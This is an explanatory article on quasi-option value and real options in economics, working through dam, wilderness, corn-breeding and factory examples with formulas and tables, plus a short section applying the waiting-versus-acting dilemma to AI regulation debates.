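# Quasi-option value and acting early to preserve reversibility

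## Irreversible decisions when more evidence is coming

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when one option is irreversible and better information is coming. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s, largely in debates over dams and wilderness. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for hydroelectric power. Leaving the valley alone has its own costs and benefits, but it also lets the government build the dam next year or in twenty years. If the government builds now, it cannot get the valley back.

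Draining the reservoir would do little to restore the original land, as Fisher and Krutilla (1983) explain in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. A muddy river drops its silt where the water slows, so sediment builds up behind the dam for as long as the dam stands. The soaked banks can slide into the reservoir when the water level falls, as happened at Brownlee Reservoir in the upper Hells Canyon in the western United States. After the dam is removed, a different community of plants and animals will settle on the altered ground.

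### The ordinary cost-benefit rule

Governments usually judge a project like this by cost-benefit analysis. The analyst puts a money value on each consequence, including the loss of whatever the project destroys. To account for uncertainty, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected value. To account for time, she counts a benefit B that arrives in t years as B/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a benefit of 100 million due in ten years counts as about 61 million now. The rule is to go ahead if the discounted expected net benefits are positive.

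An invented example shows how the rule works and where it falls short. Suppose the dam is worth 100 million after construction costs, and people are fairly sure of this because engineers can predict what a dam will produce. (The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, similarly assumes that people who might replace a forest with farmland know what the crops will yield and know much less about what the forest does.) Nobody knows what the valley is worth. There is an even chance that it holds species of great value, which would make keeping it worth 180 million, or nothing special, which would make keeping it worth nothing. The expected value of keeping it is therefore 90 million. The dam is worth 10 million more, so under the rule we would build it.

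That comparison covers only building now and keeping the valley for ever. The government could also leave the valley alone for two years, send in biologists, and decide when they report. If they find the valuable species, the government keeps the valley, which is then worth 180 million. If they find nothing, it builds the dam, which is then worth perhaps 90 million because its benefits start later. The average of the two is 135 million, well above the value of either plan the analyst compared. She calculated correctly but left out the option of waiting. As the OECD chapter stresses, the decision still rests on expected values once that option is included.

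Economists came to this problem through concern about the loss of whole environments. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) examined losses such as the clear-cutting of a redwood forest or a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon, rather than pollution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) then added the plan to decide later, using new evidence, to the analysis and named quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

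### Three conditions

Keeping a choice open has this extra worth only where uncertainty, irreversibility and learning occur together. The valley shows why each of them matters.

- Without uncertainty, the government would already know that the valley was worth, say, 90 million, the biologists could tell it nothing new, and it would build today.
- Without irreversibility, it could build today and restore the valley if the biologists' report favoured that, so it could use the report just as well with the dam standing.
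- Without learning, it would face the same coin-toss in two years' time, with two years of electricity gone.

The evidence also has to arrive in time and be able to change the decision. A survey is useless to the government if it reports after the latest date to which building can be delayed. A survey that could only put the valley's value between 70 and 85 million is also useless, because the government would build the dam at any value in that range. The OECD chapter concludes that delay gains nothing where nobody can resolve the ignorance, which counts against treating ignorance by itself as a reason to hold back.

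The prospect of better evidence can be a reason to preserve something even if nobody expects that evidence to favour preservation. Graham-Tomasi (1993) argued in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more tropical rainforest in the meantime, even though the research may well show that the forest is worth less than people now believe. In that case conservation will only have delayed logging, whereas a finding that the forest is worth more is useful only if the forest is still there. Economists call the general claim, that expecting to learn more is a reason to do less now of whatever is irreversible, the irreversibility effect. It holds for an all-or-nothing project like the dam, but later theorists found more complicated settings in which it fails.

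### Degrees of irreversibility

Few real decisions are like the dam example so far, in which the dam is strictly permanent and everything else is freely reversible. In practice, "irreversible" means impossible to undo, or so costly to undo that nobody would, and that cost varies a great deal. Graham-Tomasi reports a way of making this exact, which he credits to Jones and Ostroy. For a given budget, each position has a set of positions that someone could move to from it without overspending. One position is more flexible than another if, at every budget, its set includes everything in the other's set. Complete irreversibility is the extreme case in which nothing the decision-maker does can alter what happens next.

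Fisher and Krutilla begin with a mild case, a manufacturer who makes too much of something. His stocks pile up, he cuts the next production run, and the mistake costs him little. If he builds too large a factory, he cannot easily recover his money. This is serious for him but usually negligible for the economy as a whole, because there are plenty of other factories.

Their contrasting example is Yellowstone National Park, whose geysers could drive power stations. Congress has committed the park by law to visitors and science, but it could repeal that law if the country badly needed the energy. A commitment to generating power would be irreversible, because pumping out the superheated water would eventually lower the underground pressure until the geysers stopped, and no engineer knows how to restart Old Faithful.

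Reversing a decision can take time as well as money. A forest that loggers have cut down may need centuries to regrow fully, and people do without the old forest while they wait. Some losses are permanent, so even a perfectly regrown forest in the eastern United States would lack the woods bison and the eastern race of elk. The OECD chapter emphasizes ecology, pointing out that a secondary forest may look much like the one that farmers cleared but will differ ecologically. Fisher and Krutilla put more emphasis on what people valued. Their argument implies that a secondary forest would satisfy only some of the people who cared about the original. They compare the rest to art collectors, for whom the mere suspicion of forgery destroys most of a painting's value. On their account, how reversible a loss is depends partly on what people valued in the thing, so it is possible to replace a campground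 but probably not an undisturbed ecosystem.

The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* draws a further distinction between effects that fade once people stop sustaining them and effects that someone must work to reverse. It also argues that waiting preserves the option to act only to a degree, because delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes removes the opportunity altogether. In the valley example, the late dam had lost only a tenth of its value, and a bigger loss would have weakened the case for waiting.

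### An older "option value"

Quasi-option value is called "quasi" because "option value" already meant something else. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with giant sequoias whose ticket sales do not cover its costs, so the owner would close it. Yet many people who have never visited might pay something to keep the option of going one day, and the owner has no way of collecting that money. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traced the long dispute that followed over how to measure this option value and whether it was anything new.

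Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman gave option value its lasting definition in 1971. It is the most that a person would pay now for guaranteed access later, called the option price, minus her expected consumer's surplus. Consumer's surplus is what a visit is worth to her beyond what she has to pay for it. Suppose someone has an even chance of ever wanting to visit the park and would get 40 dollars of surplus if she did. Her expected surplus is 20 dollars, so if she would pay 23 dollars for guaranteed access, her option value is 3 dollars. Cicchetti and Freeman argued that option value is always positive for risk-averse people, who prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. It would then be a kind of insurance premium, and an analyst who left it out would undervalue the park.

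Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972 that option value can just as well be negative, and Peter Bohm agreed three years later. Buying access is also a gamble, because the buyer pays for certain and gets nothing back if she never goes. Suppose she would stay at home mainly in years when she was out of work and could least spare the money. She might then offer only 17 dollars, and her option value would be minus 3. Reiling and Anderson added that a dam's output could have an option value of its own, so even the direction of the correction is in doubt. According to the OECD chapter, leaving the premium out doesn't make much difference in practice.

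Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. The 135 million in the valley example is an average, and a risk-neutral government would still have waited for the biologists' report. The extra value comes from the government's ability to act on that report. Quasi-option value cannot be negative in the basic model, because a decision-maker can ignore new information. The terminology is still confusing, because Fisher and Krutilla called the learning-based quantity "option value", and writers on finance later used the same term for a related measure of the gain from postponing an investment.

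### The same problem in AI policy

In the valley case, the government loses little by waiting. Climate policy is harder. The OECD chapter describes two irreversibilities: governments cannot recover what they spend on controlling emissions if the danger turns out to be small, and warming that builds up during a delay may be permanent if the danger turns out to be real. Waiting for better science therefore reduces the risk of wasted spending but increases the risk of permanent warming.

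AI policy has the same structure. Some harms may become permanent before the evidence about them is clear. A restriction (any measure that halts, delays or limits the training, release or use of an AI system) also does harm if it comes too soon, and some of that harm may last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with contributions from over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly and evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

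People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation use the option argument. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses it to support restraint. In its formal model, society learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by letting time pass, and going slowly now preserves the option of halting later if the technology looks too dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes a worldwide halt well short of superintelligence. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous capabilities. Once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new systems.

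Rinehart (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He borrows from finance the idea of a real option, the right but not the obligation to act later, and argues that regulators hold one because they can legislate now or wait until they understand what needs regulating. In the meantime, he says, existing law already covers a good deal. Rinehart sees a hasty statute as the irreversible step, whereas proponents of a halt see the trained system that way. They disagree about which is harder to undo and whether the evidence will come in time to act on it.

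In 2023 a number of prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". *Technology Speed Limits*, though sympathetic to caution, judges the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because a pause would have prevented some of the learning that was supposed to justify it. The first is weaker, because the absence of harm does not show that waiting would have been a mistake. A government that waits two years for its biologists' findings, learns that the valley is ordinary and then builds the dam has not made a mistake by waiting.

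In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept part of each side's case. Like Rinehart, they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, partly because regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. But an option to regulate later is worth little to a government that would not know how to use it, and they point out that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. They argue that if this work begins only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

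## How quasi-option value is calculated

Economists worked out the formula for quasi-option value after a dispute over a dam. *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces the idea partly to a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. Conventional cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam, and losing the wild river for centuries seemed to make no difference to the result.

### Hells Canyon

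The site was Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. Idaho Power finished the last of three dams there in 1967, and by then three rival developers wanted to build another downstream. According to Spencer Banzhaf's (2016) history of John Krutilla's work, the Federal Power Commission chose a consortium of private utilities, and the Department of the Interior sued. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission to consider whether anyone should build there at all. Krutilla joined the new hearings as an expert in 1969.

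Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) set out the calculation in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*. By the usual method, the dam was worth $2.9 million a year. But other kinds of power station were getting cheaper, so the saving from hydroelectric power would shrink over time. Nobody could make a second canyon, and demand for visits to this one was growing. With both trends included and a discount rate of 9 percent, the dam's benefits had a present value of $13.8 million. Each dollar of first-year benefit from the untouched canyon had a present value of $172, because the benefit would grow with demand. The canyon therefore had to yield only about $80,000 in the first year to match the dam.

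Krutilla and Cicchetti estimated that it would yield $895,000 from fishing and hunting alone. A weakness is that they assumed, rather than measured, the value of a visitor's day ($5 for fishing, $25 for big game). But their estimate was far higher than the sum required in the first year, which never rose above about $147,000 under the other discount and growth rates they tried.

This calculation did not include quasi-option value. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed the option value of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife among the losses they had not estimated. They didn't need it to make the case for preservation, but they thought it could decide a closer case and called measuring it a research priority. The companion paper by Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti also left out learning from new evidence. It showed that a planner who can foresee wanting less development later should sometimes hold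 back now, even where current benefits favour building, because she can't reverse the development.

Arrow and Fisher, and also Henry, brought learning into the analysis. Michael Hanemann later put their argument into simpler notation and explained what kind of value quasi-option value is, in *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989). Most later accounts follow his version.

### The two-period model

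There are two periods, now and later. A public agency decides now whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent, so the agency decides again later only if it preserves the tract now. Let d1 be 1 if the agency develops now and 0 if it preserves, and define d2 the same way for the later decision.

The net benefit in the first period is B1(d1), which the agency knows. The net benefit in the second period, discounted to today, is B2(d1 + d2, θ). Here θ (theta) is the state of the world, such as whether the tract holds a valuable species. The agency knows the probability of each state but not which one is real. E[ ] means the expected value over the states.

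If the agency develops now, it gets

B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)].

This sum is the same whether or not anyone discovers θ, because the agency can no longer act on the discovery.

If the agency preserves now and learns nothing before the second decision, it has to pick the later use that is better on average. Preserving is then worth

B1(0) + max over d2 of E[B2(d2, θ)].

If θ comes to light before the second decision, the agency can pick the better use in each state. Preserving is then worth

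B1(0) + E[max over d2 of B2(d2, θ)].

The last two expressions differ only in the order of "max" and "E", that is, in whether the agency chooses before or after it knows the state. Quasi-option value is the second minus the first:

QOV = E[max over d2 of B2(d2, θ)] − max over d2 of E[B2(d2, θ)].

The model also assumes that θ becomes known at the same time whatever the agency does with the land. Fisher and Krutilla think this is realistic for wild species, because biologists learn what a plant is good for by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The argument changes when only development can produce the evidence about θ.

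### An example in full

Suppose developing the tract yields 5 now and 40 later. Preserving it yields nothing now, but later it will turn out to be worth either 100, with probability 0.3, or 10, with probability 0.7, which is 37 on average.

- Developing now gives 5 + 40 = 45.
- Preserving now without learning gives 40. The agency will have to choose between 37 on average from preservation and 40 from development, so it will develop late.
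- Preserving now with learning gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. The agency keeps the tract if it is worth 100 and develops it if it is worth only 10.

Quasi-option value is 58 − 40 = 18, which reverses the decision. An agency that expected to learn nothing would develop now, because 45 is more than 40, but one that expected the evidence should preserve, because 58 is more than 45. In the earlier valley example, waiting for the biologists was worth 135 million and waiting without them would have been worth 90 million, so quasi-option value is 45 million.

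An analyst can easily get this wrong by replacing the uncertain value with its average of 37 at the start and then ignoring the two possible values. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have done so. Arrow and Fisher first presented quasi-option value as a correction for this mistake. Suppose the agency ignores learning but has to pay a notional tax of 18 if it develops now. It will compare 40 from preserving with 45 − 18 = 27 from developing, and preserve the tract. The gap of 13 equals the true gap between 58 and 45.

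### Why it cannot be negative

Learning can raise the value of preserving but cannot lower it. The agency could choose today the use that is better on average and stick to it whatever it learns, which would give the same value as preserving without learning. It will depart from that plan only in states where the other use is better.

Jensen's inequality, the mathematical version of this argument, is that the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input. A convex function is one whose graph is straight or bends upwards. Here the function is what the agency gets if it knows the preserved tract is worth v. The graph is flat up to v = 40, because the agency will develop and get 40, and rises after that, because the agency will preserve and get v. At the average value of 37, the graph is still at 40. A straight line between the two points that can occur,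 v = 10 (where the agency gets 40) and v = 100 (where it gets 100), has a height of 58 at v = 37. Quasi-option value is the vertical distance between the line and the graph at v = 37, which is 18.

Quasi-option value would be zero if the tract could be worth only 35 or 10, because the agency would develop later whatever it discovered. On the graph, both points would be on the flat part, and the line would run along it.

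### When the decision does not change

In the example, the agency gives up 5 by waiting and gains 18. If developing yielded 25 now, it would give 65 in total and the agency should go ahead, although quasi-option value would still be 18. Arrow and Fisher said only that irreversibility lowers the benefit of developing, which one then weighs against the costs as usual, so their argument doesn't rule out all irreversible actions.

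Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving. When developing yields 25 now, the net benefit of preserving with learning is 58 − 65 = −7. That is a good reason to develop, but it is not the quasi-option value, which is 18.

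The probability that the tract is valuable also matters. With the original 5 now and 40 later, the results are as follows.

| Probability that the tract is worth 100 | Develop now | Preserve, no learning | Preserve, learning | Quasi-option value | Best choice without learning | Best choice with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 40 | 43 | 3 | Develop | Develop |
| 0.3 | 45 | 40 | 58 | 18 | Develop | Preserve |
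| 0.6 | 45 | 64 | 76 | 12 | Preserve | Preserve |

Learning changes the decision only when the probability of a valuable find is between about 0.08 and 0.39. Below that range, a find is too unlikely to justify waiting. Above it, the agency would preserve the tract even if it expected to learn nothing. Quasi-option value peaks at 20 when the probability is one third, where the two later uses are equally good on average. A very large quasi-option value therefore indicates a close decision with a lot at stake, not necessarily a valuable tract.

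These figures assume that the evidence is always right. Suppose instead that a survey is right four times in five, whether or not the tract is valuable. The agency starts with a prior probability of 0.3 that the tract is valuable. A favourable report raises this to a posterior of 0.63, so preserving is worth 67 on average and the agency preserves. An unfavourable report lowers it to 0.10 and the agency develops. Preserving now is then worth about 50, and quasi-option value falls from 18 to about 10, which still exceeds the 5 that waiting costs. If the survey were right only three times in five, quasi-option value would be 2.4, and the agency should develop now even though better evidence is coming.

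A decision-maker at the other extreme loses nothing by waiting. Costello and Kolstad study a mine owner who does not know how much environmental damage mining will do. In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, the mineral's price rises just fast enough to make a typical owner indifferent between mining now and mining later. If this owner's expected costs, including the damage, are the same as other owners', then any uncertainty about this owner's costs that time will resolve makes waiting the better choice. The result depends on that indifference, which does not hold for an ordinary dam because each year of delay loses electricity sales.

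### A value of information

Quasi-option value can differ from what the evidence is worth to the agency. In the example, the agency would develop now and get 45 if it expected no evidence. Because it expects evidence, it will preserve and get 58. The evidence is therefore worth 13, which is the most the agency should pay for a survey. The quasi-option value is 18, which is how much the evidence adds if the agency preserves the tract now. This is why Hanemann described quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, the condition being that nobody has developed the land.

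Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show that the conditional value is never smaller than the ordinary one. The two are equal if the agency would preserve in any case, as in the bottom row of the table, where both are 12. If the agency should develop in any case, the evidence is worth nothing to it, because the land will already be developed when the evidence arrives. Quasi-option value can still be 18, because it measures what the evidence would have added if the agency had waited.

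Definitions also differ between authors. The OECD chapter takes the value of waiting and subtracts the value of the better commitment, either developing now or preserving forever. In the example, that gives 58 − 45 = 13. If developing yielded 25 now, the same subtraction would give −7. Fisher and Hanemann accused Freeman of confusing this quantity with quasi-option value.

Costello and Kolstad summarize a scheme by Christian Traeger that separates the value of being free to act later from the value of learning. It compares three decision-makers. The first is naive and thinks the choice is now or never, so she values preservation at 37 in the example. The second realizes that she could also develop later but does not expect to learn anything, and values it at 40. The third expects to learn and values it at 58. The difference between the first two values, 3, is the value of being free to act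 later, and the difference between the last two, 18, is quasi-option value.

### Double counting

It is a mistake to list quasi-option value among the benefits of nature, because it belongs to the decision and not to the land. Environmental economists often add up the reasons people have for valuing a place, such as visiting it or knowing it exists, and call the sum total economic value. According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value is often wrongly included in such lists. The chapter follows a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which describes quasi-option value as a benefit of a better way of making decisions. An agency that already plans its later choices properly does not need the number, because it has already found the best decision. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman about this, though they disputed the sign of quasi-option value.

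Double-counting the gain from learning can change a decision. In the case where developing yields 25 now, developing gives 65 in total and preserving gives 58. An analyst who has modelled the later choice has already included the gain from learning in the 58. If she then adds 18 for "quasi-option value", she gets 76 and recommends preservation, which is actually worth 7 less than development. Adding the 18 is correct only if the analyst left out learning and valued preservation at 40. When a cost-benefit table lists quasi-option value separately, readers should check whether the value given for preservation already allows for a later change of mind.

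### Risk aversion and partial development

The proof holds whether or not the agency is risk-averse, because B1 and B2 can measure either money or satisfaction.

Risk aversion can even make quasi-option value smaller. Suppose someone's satisfaction rises with the square root of the total amount she gets, which is a common way to represent caution. Preserving with learning gives her a 0.3 chance of 100 and a 0.7 chance of 40, which she values the same as about 55 for certain. Preserving without learning still gives 40. Her quasi-option value in money terms is therefore about 15 instead of 18, because learning replaces a sure 40 with a gamble, even though the gamble never gives her less than 40.

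If the agency can develop part of the tract, quasi-option value still cannot be negative, but the irreversibility effect may not hold. When the choice is all or nothing, learning can only favour preserving now, because it can raise the value of preserving but does not change the value of developing. In Fisher and Krutilla's model, the agency can develop any fraction of the tract, but benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best fraction is always none or all. If benefits are not proportional, the best fraction may be in between. Hanemann showed that the prospect of learning then does not always reduce development now.

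An invented example shows how this can happen. A valley kept whole will be worth 60 later, whatever happens. Tourism and industry are equally likely to come to the region. If tourism comes, a half-developed valley will be worth 100 and a fully developed one nothing. If industry comes, a half-developed valley will be worth nothing and a fully developed one 100. Developing half the valley or all of it brings in 5 now. Without learning, the best plan is to leave the valley whole and get 60, since developing half or all of it gives 5 + 50 = 55. With learning, leaving it whole gives 100, because the agency can move to the right level of development later. Developing half of it now gives 105, because the agency can still stop there or develop the rest, so learning makes it better to develop more now.

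Such cases require an unusual pattern of benefits, in which the first half of the development is harmful and the second half is very valuable if industry comes. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) report that the original conclusion still holds where benefits are concave, meaning that each further hectare of development adds no more than the one before. Fisher and Krutilla describe another case in which it holds, where a large area divides into parcels and the value of each does not depend on what happens to the others. The agency can then make the all-or-nothing comparison for each parcel in turn, and the prospect of learning can reduce the number it develops but not increase it. They concede that this independence is less plausible than the rest of the model. It would fail, for example, if animals ranged over several parcels.

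### Perennial corn

Fisher and Hanemann used a wild relative of corn to show how an analyst might put numbers into the formula. The plant, found in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain region in the Mexican state of Jalisco, is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses. If breeders could cross it with ordinary corn, farmers might no longer have to plough and sow every year. Fisher and Krutilla had earlier estimated the possible saving in the United States at around $4 billion a year, though they called the number highly conjectural.

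Fisher and Hanemann used a simplified version of the estimated supply and demand curves for American corn. With existing seed, the supply curve starts at a price of about $1.97 a bushel. In the best case, a new variety would lower this to $1.25, and producers and consumers together would gain $6.82 billion a year. They assumed a probability of only 0.25 that preserving the habitat would bring any gain. For development, they assumed a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 0.9 probability of a positive benefit.

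On these assumptions, the expected future benefit is $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, because there is some chance that the corn will succeed and development will disappoint. The agency should therefore develop now only if development brings in at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the first period. An analyst who compared only the expected future benefits would develop the tract for any first-period gain.

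The example is partly hypothetical, as its authors admit. The wild plant was found in 1977, so they ask the reader to imagine making the decision in 1976. They also chose the probabilities themselves and set the maximum benefit of development about equal to the benefit of the corn, which is an enormous sum for a single mountain tract. The calculation shows that quasi-option value can be substantial even where development looks four times as good on average, but it is not evidence of what the Sierra de Manantlán was worth.

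Few empirical estimates of quasi-option value exist, and they differ on how much it matters. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation. But quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. The chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The loss from committing to the improvement at once, instead of deciding a year later with more information, was over 75 percent of the average amount that people would pay for it. In that case the value of waiting counted against an environmental measure, because the irreversible step was spending money on the lake.

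## The value of postponing an investment

Companies also spend money they cannot get back when they build a factory or drill a well, and finance theorists have their own measure of what a company gains by waiting. Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977, and Rinehart applies it to AI laws. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should use such an option, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the theory to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

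Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares an opportunity to invest with a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner of a call option profits if the share price rises and can let the option expire if it falls. A firm that can build a factory is in much the same position until it builds. The money it then spends is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover. A steel plant is useful only for making steel, so if demand for steel falls, the plant's resale value falls too.

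### The widget factory

Dixit and Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either fall to $100 or rise to $300, with equal odds, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of $200 a year starting next year is worth 200/0.1 = $2,000 today.

- Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600.
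- Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth 0.5 × (300 + 3,000 − 1,600)/1.1 = 773.

Waiting is worth 173 more to the firm than building now, even though building now satisfies the ordinary rule, since 600 is greater than zero. This difference is the option value of postponement, the gain from being free to decide later compared with having to decide now or never.

The firm could not get this gain by insuring against a fall in the price. If it sold next year's widgets in advance at the expected price of $200, it would remove the risk from a factory built today, but the factory would still be worth only $600. Waiting is better because the firm can avoid building a factory that loses money.

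If the factory cost less than about $1,283, the firm should build it at once, even though it would regret doing so if the price fell.

### Why only bad news matters

Waiting costs the firm $200 in lost sales but saves it about $145 by delaying the $1,600 payment for a year, so the net cost is about $55. Waiting also lets the firm avoid owning a factory that cost $1,600 but is worth only $1,100. That $500 loss would come next year with a probability of one half, so avoiding it is worth 0.5 × $500/1.1 = $227 today. Subtracting the net cost of waiting gives $173 again.

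The high price of $300 does not affect the gap between building now and waiting. If the good outcome were $500 instead, building now would be worth 1,600 and waiting 1,773, so the gap would still be 173, because the firm would build and receive the higher price under either plan. If the bad outcome were $50 instead of $100, the gap would grow to 423.

The economist Yishay Maoz credits this "Bad News Principle" to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke. An earlier version of that work, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), states that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information is worth. Here deferring costs 55 and the information is worth 227, so the firm should wait. The decision depends on the chance of a fall as well as the size of the loss, and with the original prices the firm should wait only if that chance is above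 12 percent.

### How high the hurdle should be

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. Real prices keep moving, so a firm that waited for certainty would never build anything. McDonald and Siegel asked how valuable a project must become before a firm should stop waiting. In Pindyck's version of their model, the cost I is fixed and the project's value V rises and falls at random. The answer depends on three rates:

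- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- δ (delta) is the payout rate, the yearly income that the firm misses by not yet owning the project, as a share of the project's value. For a block of flats, it would be the net rent.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V.

The firm should invest once V reaches

V* = β/(β − 1) × I,

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

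The number β (beta) measures how heavily the firm should discount a gain received only if the project's value rises far enough. A dollar payable when the value first rises from V to V* is worth (V/V*)^β dollars today. A plan to invest at V* is therefore worth (V/V*)^β × (V* − I). A higher target brings a bigger profit, but the project's value will take longer to reach it and may never do so. The formula for V* gives the target that maximizes the plan's value.

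Suppose the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. Then r − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04, and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The hurdle is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If a plant costs 100 million and is worth 150 million, building it now yields a profit of 50 million. Waiting until its value reaches 200 million is worth (150/200)² × 100, or about 56 million. McDonald and Siegel also found in simulations that, for reasonable rates, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

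With the other two rates still at 4 percent, the hurdle changes with volatility as follows.

| Volatility | β | Project value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |

More uncertainty raises the hurdle for investing because it makes the option to wait more valuable without changing the profit from investing today. Large rises in value benefit both a firm that has built and one that is waiting to build, but large falls hurt only the firm that has built. Greater volatility therefore gives even a firm that is indifferent to risk more reason to wait. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict, paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

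The formula is less precise in practice than it looks. Using the risk-free rate requires a traded asset, or mix of assets, whose price moves exactly with the project's value. Such an asset probably exists for an oil field, but may not exist for a new kind of product. Pindyck points out that without one, the analyst has to choose a discount rate and has no general theory of which rate is right.

### Two measures of option value

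The option value of postponement resembles quasi-option value, and Fisher argued that they are the same. He wanted to give environmental economists a "license" to use results from finance. He rewrote Dixit and Pindyck's measure in the notation of the two-period model, and the terms for acting now dropped out, leaving the formula for quasi-option value.

Those terms drop out only if the decision-maker would hold back now even without expecting to learn anything. The factory's owner would instead build now and get 600, because committing today to build next year, whatever the price, would be worth only (2,200 − 1,600)/1.1 = 545. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which gives 773 − 545 = 227. The Dixit–Pindyck measure, like the OECD chapter, instead subtracts the value of the better choice between building now and never building, which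 gives 773 − 600 = 173.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, identified the flaw in Fisher's proof. They split the option value of postponement into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delay when nobody learns anything. For the factory, delay alone loses about 55, so the quasi-option value is 227 but the option value of postponement is only 173 (figures are rounded). Fisher conceded the point that year.

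Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, responded to an earlier version of the criticism by showing that the two option values can be equal when holding back is the best choice even without learning. For example, both are 12 for the tract of wild land with a 60 percent chance of being valuable.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation, which he had set out a year earlier in a working paper, *What's the Option?* (2013). When waiting is at least as good as acting now,

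option value of postponement = QOV + SOV − max(NPV, 0).

Net present value (NPV) is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. Simple option value (SOV) is Traeger's name for the gain from being free to act later if nothing is learned in the meantime. In the original example of the tract, NPV is 45 − 37 = 8, SOV is 3 and quasi-option value is 18, so the option value of postponement is 18 + 3 − 8 = 13.

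When acting now is better than waiting, the option value of postponement is zero. It cannot be negative, because someone with the option to wait doesn't have to use it. It is therefore 0 for the tract that yields 25 now, whereas the OECD chapter's subtraction gave −7.

The Dixit–Pindyck figure can also be the larger one. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, a 2015 paper that translates both measures into financial options, shows that this happens when a project would lose money today but should be profitable if the firm started it later. The paper also explains quasi-option value as the smaller of two amounts. An owner committed to building the factory next year would gain 227 from being able to cancel if the price fell, while an owner committed to never building it would gain 773 from being able to build if the price rose. If she could not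 learn the price before deciding, she would choose the better of those commitments, which is to build, so learning adds only 227.

### Which figure to compare with what

An analyst can calculate an option value correctly and still make the wrong decision by comparing it with the wrong figure. The factory's option value of 173 already has the net present value of 600 subtracted from it, so the firm should wait if the option value is positive, even if it is less than 600. The quasi-option value of 227 should be compared with 55 rather than 600, because the firm loses only 55 by delaying.

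| Quantity | Factory | Tract | Wait if it is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting with learning | 773 | 58 | the value of acting now (600; 45) |
| Quasi-option value | 227 | 18 | the cost of delay without learning (55; 5) |
| Option value of postponement | 173 | 13 | zero |

Pindyck also makes the first comparison another way, by counting the lost option as a cost of building. The factory then costs 1,600 + 773 = 2,373, which is more than the 2,200 it is worth.

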